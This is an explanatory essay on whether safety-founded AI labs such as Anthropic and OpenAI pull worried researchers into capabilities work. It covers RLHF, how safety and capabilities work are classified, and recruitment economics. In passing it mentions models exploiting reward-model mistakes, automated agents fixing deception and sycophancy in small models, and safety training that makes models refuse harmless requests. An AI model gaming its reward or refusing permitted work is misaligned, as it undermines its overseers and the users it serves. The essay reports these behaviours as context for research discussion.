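# Do safety-founded AI labs draw worried researchers into capabilities work?

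## Why people who fear AI work at the labs that build it

Frontier labs are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The founders of some frontier labs said that reducing the risks of AI was a main reason for starting them, and these safety-founded labs have hired many people who worry that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. Some observers think these recruits mostly end up making AI more powerful, while others think hiring them puts more careful people close to the important decisions.

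*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, with no threshold for model size or training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. The companies counted as frontier developers also change. In a summer 2024 guide, reproduced in full in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders. Its *What should you do next?* gives OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI as examples.

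### How labs build models and divide the work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a frontier model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a language model learns to predict text by working through billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the resulting "base model" in post-training. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the training rewards the kind they prefer. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few researchers outside the large companies can build their own to study.

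Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply. Capabilities teams plan and run pretraining, design post-training that improves a model's mathematics or programming, and find ways to use chips more efficiently. Safety work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Safety teams test models for dangerous abilities and deception, study a model's internal computation to learn why it behaves as it does, and look for ways to supervise systems whose output people cannot easily check. Some work is hard to classify, such as RLHF, which makes a model both better behaved and easier to sell.

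These definitions are based on effect, not motive. A safety-motivated researcher is someone who chose to work on AI largely to reduce its risks, and who may now work on either kind of team.

### Two labs that promised to be safer

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to advance AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", free of any need to make money, and warned of the damage that human-level AI could do "if built or used incorrectly". The release reprinted that day in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015) also said that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same wording, but OpenAI's own page now lacks the word "safely". In 2021, seven former OpenAI employees, some of whom had worked on the early large language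 model GPT-3, founded a rival, Anthropic, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic (2021) introduced itself as "an AI safety and research company". Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) recounts how the new company relied on the contrast between a reckless OpenAI and a principled Anthropic.

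Anthropic emphasized safety more in presenting itself than OpenAI did, which focused mostly on who would benefit from AI. But building more capable systems was part of Anthropic's plan from the start. In the launch announcement, Dario Amodei said the goal was research that would let the company build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems".

### What worried people give as their reasons

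The central fear is that people will build systems more competent than themselves without knowing how to control those systems' goals. Anthropic later argued that developers would have great trouble checking the work of a system that outclasses human experts, just as a chess novice has trouble spotting a grandmaster's bad moves. Researchers call the task of making a system's goals match what its developers intend "alignment".

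People inside the labs sincerely hold this fear, or at least say so in public despite some harm to their employers. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over these dangers in September 2026, two colleagues who were staying backed parts of the warning (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern rises with seniority.

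One reason to work at a frontier lab despite fearing AI is access to large models. Anthropic argued that these models differ in kind from small ones, with abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably, so researchers who study only small models will miss the problems that matter. The company acknowledged that safety-motivated research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying systems far behind the frontier.

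A second reason is the belief that somebody will build the technology regardless. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, calls Anthropic's position "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety. Marks described the industry less flatteringly, saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure as well as fear of less responsible competitors.

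Joe Carlsmith explained both his fear of AI and his decision to join a lab in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He had spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, much of it studying catastrophic risk from AI, and was leaving to help write the document that specifies Claude's character. He put the probability that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that no company, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He still judged Anthropic to be good for the world on balance, though with less confidence than he would have liked. He argued that frontier companies can do some things better than outsiders can, such as alignment research on the newest models, credible demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and lobbying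 for regulation as industry leaders. He thought Anthropic was unusually likely to do these things, and that this outweighed its part in speeding up the race.

The case for working at these labs depends heavily on the premise that others would build the technology anyway. Carlsmith called this the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence given current knowledge, and held that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company to try. But he also argued that a person can do good inside an organisation that does harm on balance, if their particular work has the opposite effect, so his own choice to work at Anthropic did not rest on whether the company does more good than harm.

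### Two hypotheses that people run together

Others who share the fear reach the opposite conclusion about the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Behind such disagreements lie two hypotheses about what a safety mission does:

- The diversion hypothesis: a lab's safety mission recruits people who fear AI, and those people then mostly advance capabilities.
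- The composition hypothesis: a lab's safety mission makes careful people a larger share of those who work at the frontier than they would otherwise be.

Critics of safety-founded labs tend to argue that the labs draw worried researchers into capabilities work (diversion), while defenders tend to argue that a safety mission changes who works in the field (composition). These claims can both be true, because the first is about how recruits spend their working time and the second is about how the workforce differs from the one that would exist if no lab had offered a safety mission. Evidence for one is therefore not evidence against the other, though both sides tend to argue as if it were.

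Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing frontier labs employ 1,000 researchers, 200 of whom (20%) are safety-motivated. A new safety-founded lab then hires 200 people from outside the frontier, 150 of them safety-motivated. This raises the safety-motivated share of frontier researchers to 350 out of 1,200, or 29%. If 110 of the 150 safety-motivated recruits (73%) take capabilities jobs, both hypotheses are true in this example.

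Now suppose that the new lab takes the same 200 people from the existing labs, which replace them with researchers who have no special concern about safety. Three-quarters of the new lab's researchers are safety-motivated, which seems to strongly support the composition hypothesis when viewed from inside that lab. But the frontier labs together still have only 200 safety-motivated researchers, now out of 1,200, so their share has fallen to 17%. A high proportion of worried people inside one lab is therefore weak evidence that the frontier as a whole has become more careful. Using motive as a stand-in for care may also overstate how careful these researchers are, since a person may join out of concern for safety and then work no differently from anyone else.

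### Six claims on which the answer turns

Even if both hypotheses are true, we still don't know whether safety-founded labs make AI more or less dangerous. The answer depends on six claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

The claim about recruitment is that a lab's safety mission attracts people who fear AI. This is plausible for Anthropic's early years. Most of its first employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan, and many from effective altruism, a movement whose followers use evidence to decide how their giving and work can help others most. The company now has more than 5,000 employees, and some of those who joined later may have come for the pay or because the work interested them, and would have joined a lab with no safety mission.

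The counterfactual effect of taking a job is the difference between what happens if a person takes it and what would have happened if they had not. It depends on replaceability, or how closely the next-best candidate would match the person hired. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes safety researchers who feel caught because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they risk taking part in enormous harm if they continue. If an equally skilled candidate is available, a worried person who takes a capabilities job does little to speed up AI, but by the same reasoning, taking a safety job may add little safety.

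In principle, one can count how many recruits do each kind of work. The staffing ratio is the number of people doing capabilities work for each person doing safety work. Judging whether a ratio is good or bad also requires a break-even ratio, which is the number of extra capabilities researchers one thinks an extra safety researcher offsets. In the first version of the example above, if everyone else at the new lab does capabilities work, the lab adds 160 capabilities researchers and 40 safety researchers, a ratio of four to one. Someone with a break-even ratio of ten would welcome the lab, but someone with a break-even ratio of two would not. The count is harder to interpret because some people take capabilities jobs to build career capital (the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make a person more useful later) and intend to move into safety work afterwards.

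Recruits may also change their minds about the danger. Belief drift is a change of view that comes from a person's surroundings or interests rather than from evidence the person would endorse. Carlsmith took the possibility seriously because a company can become an echo chamber and because staff who own shares in their employer have a reason to want it to prosper. He planned to stay in touch with people who held other opinions and to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his colleagues, since some of what he learned inside might be true. Drift is hard to test for because, from outside, a researcher who has absorbed the company's outlook looks much the same as one who has learned something. Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned suggests that the fear does not simply fade with long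 service, though this is one insider's impression.

The composition hypothesis matters most if careful people can change what a lab does. They could make up more of the staff without gaining more say over when to release a model or slow its training. Anthropic says it also wants to influence other companies. A spokesperson told Nolan that it had sought to start "a race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete to be careful. Benton thinks competition instead pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. Carlsmith had hopes for Anthropic but was wary of any story in which it does good while severely damaging its commercial success.

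The last claim is that frontier labs draw worried researchers away from independent safety research, which is done outside those labs in nonprofits, universities or government institutes. Carlsmith counted this among the real objections to his own move. He wrote that gathering so much of the field's talent at one company could encourage groupthink, make people slower to criticise that company, and deprive other places where the same people might do more good. He accepted that he was adding to the problem. Benton, by contrast, left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses the risks of AI systems.

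## What separates safety work from capabilities work

Whether worried recruits mostly advance capabilities depends on what counts as capabilities work, which people in the field disagree about. Some classify work by the researcher's intention, some by the team's name, and some by the work's effect, often without saying which. The definitions given earlier classify it by effect.

### Intention, team name and effect

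A researcher's motive is a poor guide to the consequences of their work. Someone who fears AI can build something that mainly makes it more profitable, and fixing a flaw that would have caused a catastrophe doesn't require ever having thought about catastrophe. Sorting by intention would also make the diversion hypothesis false by definition, since whatever a safety-motivated researcher did would count as safety work. It still appeals to people because arguments about research labels are often about character. On the Effective Altruism Forum, TW123 suggested that people who argue over "alignment" and "capabilities" often want to know whether someone is a good person for doing the research.

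Outsiders who count staff often have little to use besides team names, which the labs choose. Anthropic describes its Engineering team as building the systems that make Claude "reliable and trustworthy", which could cover both preventing security failures and keeping training runs going. In 2024, an OpenAI advertisement for alignment researchers sought engineers who wanted to push the frontiers of what language models could accomplish.

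The effect of the work ultimately matters most, but it is hard to judge. Richard Ngo argued in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that important discoveries tend to be useful in many areas, in ways that only become clear as research progresses. Researchers also disagree about which effects are good. Someone who thinks alignment is extremely difficult may consider most existing safety research useless or harmful. Ngo added that most machine learning research improves performance on narrow tasks and is neither alignment nor capabilities work, so comparisons that count all of it as capabilities work are misleading.

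Even if researchers could predict the effects of their work perfectly, it would sometimes be unclear whether the work counted as safety or capabilities. The forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. If an aligned system is one that does what its user intends, then a chess program that wins more games is both more aligned and more capable, because its user intends it to win.

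Ngo proposed judging research by its character instead. In his scheme, alignment research focuses on rare, worst-case misbehaviour and tries to understand a model's internal reasoning, while capabilities research tries to improve average performance by any method that works. This may help a researcher choose a project, but it does not establish what effects the project will have. Ngo put the abstract theory of agents at the far alignment end of his scheme, but he also noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on that theory, kept some of its research secret for fear of advancing capabilities.

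### How RLHF works

RLHF is the case people argue about most, and how it works helps explain why. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A neural network called a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the robot's controller then practised to earn high scores from it. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach the backflip. The paper gives a safety reason for the work, that it might ease concerns about AI systems with the wrong objectives, and a capabilities reason, that it could greatly expand the uses of reinforcement learning.

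A reward model gives each option a score, r. For two options A and B, it estimates the chance that a person will prefer A as

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted chance that people choose A is about 73%. If people choose B more than about 27% of the time, training moves the two scores closer together. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts who will win.

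OpenAI then adapted the method to language models. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn GPT-3 into a model called InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
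3. The language model answered new requests, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty discouraged it from drifting far from the version produced in the first step, because a model can otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. For the largest InstructGPT model, the final training step took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF had done more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size.

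The safety gains were less impressive. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the team prioritized helpfulness during training and left refusals to later work, so the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. The project counts as safety work by team name because OpenAI's Alignment team ran it, but it made the model much more useful and more likely to obey people who wanted to misuse it, as well as more truthful.

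### Did RLHF bring commercial AI forward?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people who worried about AI blamed the safety researchers who had developed RLHF for starting a commercial race.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that training on good example conversations would have worked almost as well. He also thought researchers could not make much progress on harder alignment problems before trying the basic solutions. His rough guess was that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

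Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was nearly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities research as roughly $10 billion of extra investment. He also pointed out that no other capabilities-focused lab had built its own RLHF system by then except Anthropic, which he set aside because many of the same people worked there. This is a good argument against the claim that RLHF was about to arrive anyway, although a lab that was slow to build it might still have done so once a competitor's product showed its value.

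Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mainly to its free, convenient chat interface and to the public not having noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought powerful AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka's estimate was closer to eight to sixteen weeks.

The commenters used two comparisons to judge how much RLHF mattered. OpenAI had released one version of its model trained on highly rated answers and a later version trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, while a commenter who had tried the earlier version found ChatGPT clearly better at conversation. But OpenAI may have changed the training data as well, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF. Habryka's other example was Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which an outside observer guessed had not gone through RLHF. Habryka took its failures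 as a sign of how much RLHF mattered commercially, but others replied that Microsoft had trained it badly. Neither comparison is strong evidence of how long the industry would have waited for RLHF without safety researchers.

One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work could not have done much for safety either. Christiano replied that it matters when and how something happens. That is fair, but timing and manner matter just as much for the commercial effects. Like the replaceability argument in hiring, the claim that others would have developed RLHF anyway reduces both the harm and the benefit attributed to the work, so it cannot show that the work did more good than harm. Safety researchers probably made RLHF available sooner, but nobody has shown whether by weeks or by years.

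### Kidd's claim that the line cannot be drawn

Ryan Kidd is co-executive director of MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he told host Nathan Labenz that "all safety work is capabilities work". People often compare capabilities work to a plane's engine and safety work to its steering. Kidd argued that better steering also leads to a faster engine. Once RLHF made language models do what people wanted, more people wanted to use them, and they then wanted more capable models.

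Kidd could imagine only one way to do safety research without affecting capabilities before the system's release. A completely loyal team with enormous resources would have to work in secret until the end. He thought this would be very difficult.

He was less sure about RLHF itself, saying he was "on the fence, 50-50" about whether it had sped up capabilities unnecessarily. He thought someone else would soon have developed it, since the idea was already in circulation, but agreed that it had helped start the ChatGPT boom. He also doubted that another year or two without ChatGPT would have produced much more safety research, because the field was so small then.

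Kidd is probably right that useful safety research nearly always has some effect on capabilities, but the risk varies between projects. His own doubts about RLHF imply that some projects speed up capabilities more than they need to. Classifying a job depends on how much it advances safety and how much it advances capabilities, and Kidd offered no general rule for judging this.

### Refusals, interpretability and automated research

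Training a model to refuse harmful requests can be safety work or ordinary product development. Refusing to help someone make a biological weapon may prevent a catastrophe if users can't easily get around the refusal, whereas avoiding offensive jokes mainly protects the maker's reputation. In the argument over RLHF, Habryka said that the biggest problem with earlier attempts to build chatbots had been keeping them from saying controversial things. Safety training can also make a product worse by teaching the model to refuse harmless requests.

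Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, could help developers discover that a model is hiding something from them, and it could also help them improve the model's performance. Ngo gives the example of activation steering, in which researchers change a model's behaviour by directly adjusting its internal activity. Depending on what they adjust, the same technique can make a model more honest or better at a task.

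AI systems that carry out alignment research are even harder to classify. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes research agents built from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to fix ten faults in small AI models, including deception and a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and built on those that scored well. For all ten faults, their top-scoring method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen.

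The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced safety researchers, who worked on seven of the faults and had up to eight hours. The comparison favoured the agents because only they could test and revise their ideas.

The methods themselves look like safety work. The team rejected any that clearly damaged general abilities. The models' scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, though by amounts that could be due to chance. InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, whereas any side effect on capabilities here was negative.

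The agent system differs from the methods it found because someone could replace the deception tests with mathematics tests and use the same kind of system for capabilities work. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* announced that the company was releasing the software for others to use. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying to correct an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A lab that can align a new model in a few days may make it safer, but may also be able to release it sooner.

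An earlier 2026 study combined the two effects more closely. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, which could help people supervise systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the share of the strong model's performance that a method recovered, with 1.0 matching a model trained on correct answers. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports that they reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. A method that gets nearly full performance without correct answers would also be valuable to any capabilities team.

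### The dispute over the Fellows' projects

Both automated-research studies came at least partly from the Anthropic Fellows Program, a mentorship scheme for safety research. Its earlier work had led to an online dispute over a similar problem in August 2025, when a critic argued that two of the six papers from the latest round were not primarily about safety. One showed that reasoning models sometimes do worse when they reason longer, and only one of its sections dealt with AI risk. The other presented a way to train models on tasks without correct answers, which could improve the training of frontier models, according to the paper's summary.

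One defender accepted that about one project in six was not mainly about safety and that another served both purposes. He thought this was a good ratio because research often goes in directions that researchers did not plan. Others defended the training method as a step towards supervising systems whose work people cannot check. The critic replied that, by this reasoning, any technique that uses AI to help train better AI would count as safety research.

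The critic then asked whether this was "safetywashing", which means presenting capabilities research as safety research. A defender who knew many of the researchers said they sincerely cared about safety. Others answered that sincere people can still drift towards whatever benefits their employer. The two sides mostly agreed about what the papers contained, and more facts about the papers would not have settled whether the researchers' sincerity mattered.

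Six papers are too few to show how much of the programme's work goes into safety, especially as one very influential paper could outweigh the rest. But the critic also argued that people who apply to work on safety should know beforehand that they may end up working on something else, and that point does not depend on the exact share.

### A working classification

The most useful approach is to classify tasks by their expected direct effect on AI systems and to record the researcher's motive separately. This classification excludes indirect effects through revenue, investment or reputation, because almost every job at a lab has them, including accounting. Those effects matter when deciding whether to work at the lab, but they do little to distinguish safety work from capabilities work.

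| Category | Expected direct effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Mainly makes serious harm less likely | Testing for dangerous abilities; training a model not to deceive; refusing help with weapons |
| Capabilities | Mainly makes AI able to do more, or to do it faster or more cheaply | Running pretraining; improving programming ability; using chips more efficiently |
| Mixed | Does both to a substantial degree, with no clear main effect | RLHF for general helpfulness; training strong models under weak supervision; building automated alignment researchers |
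| Other | Does little of either | Sales; preventing merely embarrassing answers; most narrow applications |

Interpretability counts as safety work when researchers use it to find dangerous faults, and as mixed work when they also use it to improve performance. A researcher can move between these categories while staying on the same team, so a team's name is weak evidence of what its members do.

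The classification of mixed work can greatly change a lab's staffing ratio. Suppose a lab has 100 people on safety work, 200 on mixed work and 700 on capabilities work. Counting the mixed group as capabilities staff gives nine capabilities workers for each safety worker, while counting it as safety staff gives about 2.3.

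## How a safety mission helps a lab recruit

A safety mission gives a lab something to offer besides money. One way to see how this affects who joins is to treat the mission as part of the pay, worth whatever amount a candidate would give up each year to work for it. The candidate accepts the lab's offer when

pay + value of the mission > best rival offer.

The rival offer includes the cash value of anything the candidate prefers about the rival, such as better colleagues. The mission's value is zero for a candidate who is indifferent to it, and negative for one who thinks the lab makes the world less safe.

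Suppose a safety-founded lab offers two equally skilled engineers, Ana and Tom, $500,000 a year each, and a rival offers them $700,000 each. Ana would give up as much as $300,000 a year to work for a lab that takes the dangers of AI seriously, while Tom would give up only $50,000. The lab's offer is worth $800,000 to Ana and $550,000 to Tom, so Ana accepts it and Tom goes to the rival. The lab has hired the more worried engineer without asking either of them about AI risk, and it pays her $200,000 a year less than the rival would have.

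If the lab raises its offer to $750,000, Tom joins too, and so would an engineer who didn't care about the mission. The mission therefore sorts candidates best when the lab pays less than its rivals.

The condition predicts who joins, but not which job they get. If Ana values working at the lab equally in any role, she will accept a pretraining job as readily as a safety job, and which one she gets will depend on the lab's vacancies. But if safety work there is worth $300,000 to her and pretraining work only $100,000, the pretraining job is worth $600,000 to her in total, and she turns it down. A safety mission can therefore make capabilities staff cheaper to hire only if recruits care more about the employer than the task.

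### What economists have found elsewhere

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, studied organisations such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits, whose workers often share the employer's aims. They argued that matching workers to a mission they believe in makes an organisation more efficient and reduces its need to tie pay closely to results. But such staff can become conservative and resist change, which might be an advantage in an AI lab if managers wanted to drop a safety commitment. The comparison with Anthropic is loose, though, because few civil servants can expect to get rich from their employer's success.

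There is more direct evidence that researchers accept lower pay for work they value. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the offers that individual biologists received from different employers before choosing a job. Firms that allowed their scientists to publish offered about 25% less on average. The result depended on comparing offers to the same person, probably because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom, which can hide the discount in comparisons between people. Comparing average pay at two AI labs would have the same problem. Publishing also helps a scientist's later career, so some of the discount may have been an investment.

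### Who stays and who moves

The public evidence on frontier labs mostly covers where people work and includes little about the offers they turned down. The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers to find investments and help its companies hire. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports newer figures from the British firm Zeki Data, whose analysis covers 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies.

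| Company | Staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Researchers and engineers gained for each one lost (Zeki, in Nolan) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention figures are weak evidence for the pull of a safety mission. Anthropic was only two percentage points ahead of DeepMind, which had attracted many of its staff with open-ended science. SignalFire took its data from self-reported LinkedIn profiles, and its figure for Meta covers the whole company. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* explains that Anthropic's 80% refers to people hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 in one early year, according to Pasricha in *Pro Weekly*, so the figure probably describes a few hundred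 people at most. SignalFire's later report, *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025), lists Google, Netflix, Apple, Microsoft and Amazon as the companies that set the standard for keeping engineers, and none of them was founded to make AI safe.

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. If these ratios compare the numbers of people moving, they partly reflect the sizes of the companies. If a lab with 2,000 engineers and a lab with 500 each lose 2% of them to the other, 40 people move one way and 10 the other, even though neither lab is more attractive. SignalFire said that some of the imbalance was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup". It attributed the rest to researchers' autonomy, flexible working, a lack of office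 politics over titles, and engineers' fondness for Claude, and did not list safety as a reason.

Zeki's figures need a similar correction, since any company hiring quickly will have many arrivals for each departure. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If those rates applied in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people for every 100 it had at the start of the year, and OpenAI lost about 21. So growth doesn't explain the whole difference between the two labs, but these figures can't show that the mission explains the rest.

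Zeki also found that, of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% joined Meta and 14% joined OpenAI. Meta attracted nearly as many of them as Anthropic, though it wasn't founded for safety. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of large cash offers, poor morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own stock in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish, which might drive researchers away if they value publishing as much as Stern's biologists did.

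Colleagues also attract recruits. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, and two of his AlphaFold colleagues soon followed. The effect of colleagues is hard to separate from that of the mission, because a lab may attract its first safety researchers with its mission and later ones with the people it has already hired.

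### Safety specialists who changed labs

The case that a safety mission helps a lab recruit is stronger for people who already specialise in safety. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 over safety concerns and joined Anthropic later that month. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* reports that he went there to work on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check, training strong models under weaker supervisors, and automating alignment research. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led alignment work there, moved to Anthropic that August but left within months.

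Andrea Vallone followed in January 2026, joining Anthropic's alignment team. She had spent three years at OpenAI and founded its Model Policy research team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. In her last year there, she led research on how models should respond to users who show emotional over-reliance or early signs of mental distress, according to her own description, quoted in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (Field, 2026).

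The same week, three founding members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, returned to OpenAI (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup*). Brandom (2026), in *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*, covered their return alongside Vallone's departure and wrote that Anthropic was still drawing alignment researchers away from OpenAI. The recruitment condition would predict roughly this pattern. A lab can attract experienced builders without much of a safety pitch, but researchers who care most about safety will tend to choose the lab they think takes it most seriously.

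Leike and Vallone both moved from one safety job to another, so neither was diverted into capabilities work. Well-known specialists can choose their work, but a young engineer drawn by the same mission may have to take whatever job is open. The two moves also didn't add any careful people to frontier labs as a whole, since both researchers already worked at one.

### Turning down Meta

In summer 2025, Meta offered researchers at other labs very large sums to join its new Superintelligence Labs. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*, Burleigh (2025) relays Amodei's account that many of his staff turned Meta down and that some would not even speak to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei refused to match the offers. According to OODA Loop, he said matching them would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached.

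TechRepublic names two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who reportedly left Anthropic for Meta. Sohail notes in *Anthropic Co-Founder Says Meta Attempted The Same Multi-Million-Dollar Tactic* that 40% of the 44 people on an early list of Meta's new unit had previously worked at OpenAI. That fits the idea that Anthropic's staff were harder to tempt, but OpenAI was also larger, so Meta had more people there to recruit.

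Some of the people who turned down $100 million from Meta may have done so out of devotion to the mission, but they also had a financial reason to stay. Shibu (2025) reported in *'We Don't Negotiate'* that Anthropic was close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion. When it went public in November 2026, the offer price valued it at $1.5 trillion, almost nine times as much. Ignoring the effect of newly issued shares, an employee who held $11 million of stock in summer 2025 would have had nearly $100 million at the listing. Nobody could have been sure of that when Meta made its offers, but anyone who expected Anthropic to keep growing might have stayed without caring about safety at all.

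### Pay that no longer requires a sacrifice

In the example, Ana's choice revealed her motives because she gave up $200,000 a year. Few people joining Anthropic now make an obvious sacrifice. Fortune (2026) reports base salaries above $400,000, and Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts the total wage cost per employee at well over $1 million a year. Some recruits may still have turned down more elsewhere, but such high pay makes it harder to infer people's motives from their decision to join.

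Stock has made the difference larger for those who came early. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) estimates that employees held $232 billion of stock at the offer price, or about $44 million each. If that total includes the seven founders, who have about $19.9 billion apiece, everyone else averages roughly $18 million. The later *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down* (Fore, 2026) estimates that 598 non-founder employees have more than $100 million each. On those assumptions, the other 4,700 or so employees average at most about $7 million each.

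The earliest employees' motives are the easiest to believe. Most came from the AI safety community. They joined before anyone could know what the stock would be worth, so their wealth in 2026 is little evidence of why they accepted the job in 2021.

### Asking candidates about their values

Anthropic also tries to judge candidates' motives directly. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), every candidate has a culture interview, where they describe a moral quandary they have faced and how they handled it. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. Others recalled a more general question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue, perhaps because interviewers work from suggested questions rather than a fixed script.

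Daniela Amodei has said that Anthropic has held culture interviews since its founding, but two former employees told Axios that the interview question about stock was added later. Candidates were describing the question online by 2025. A source also told Axios that Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

A candidate who stands to gain millions can easily work out the best answer to such questions. One anonymous applicant told the interviewer that they would not be happy to see the stock fall to zero, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Other candidates can read that account before their own interviews, and some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The interview may still put off people who find the subject silly, or identify those who have never thought about it. But it is a much weaker test than asking someone to accept less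 money than a rival has offered.

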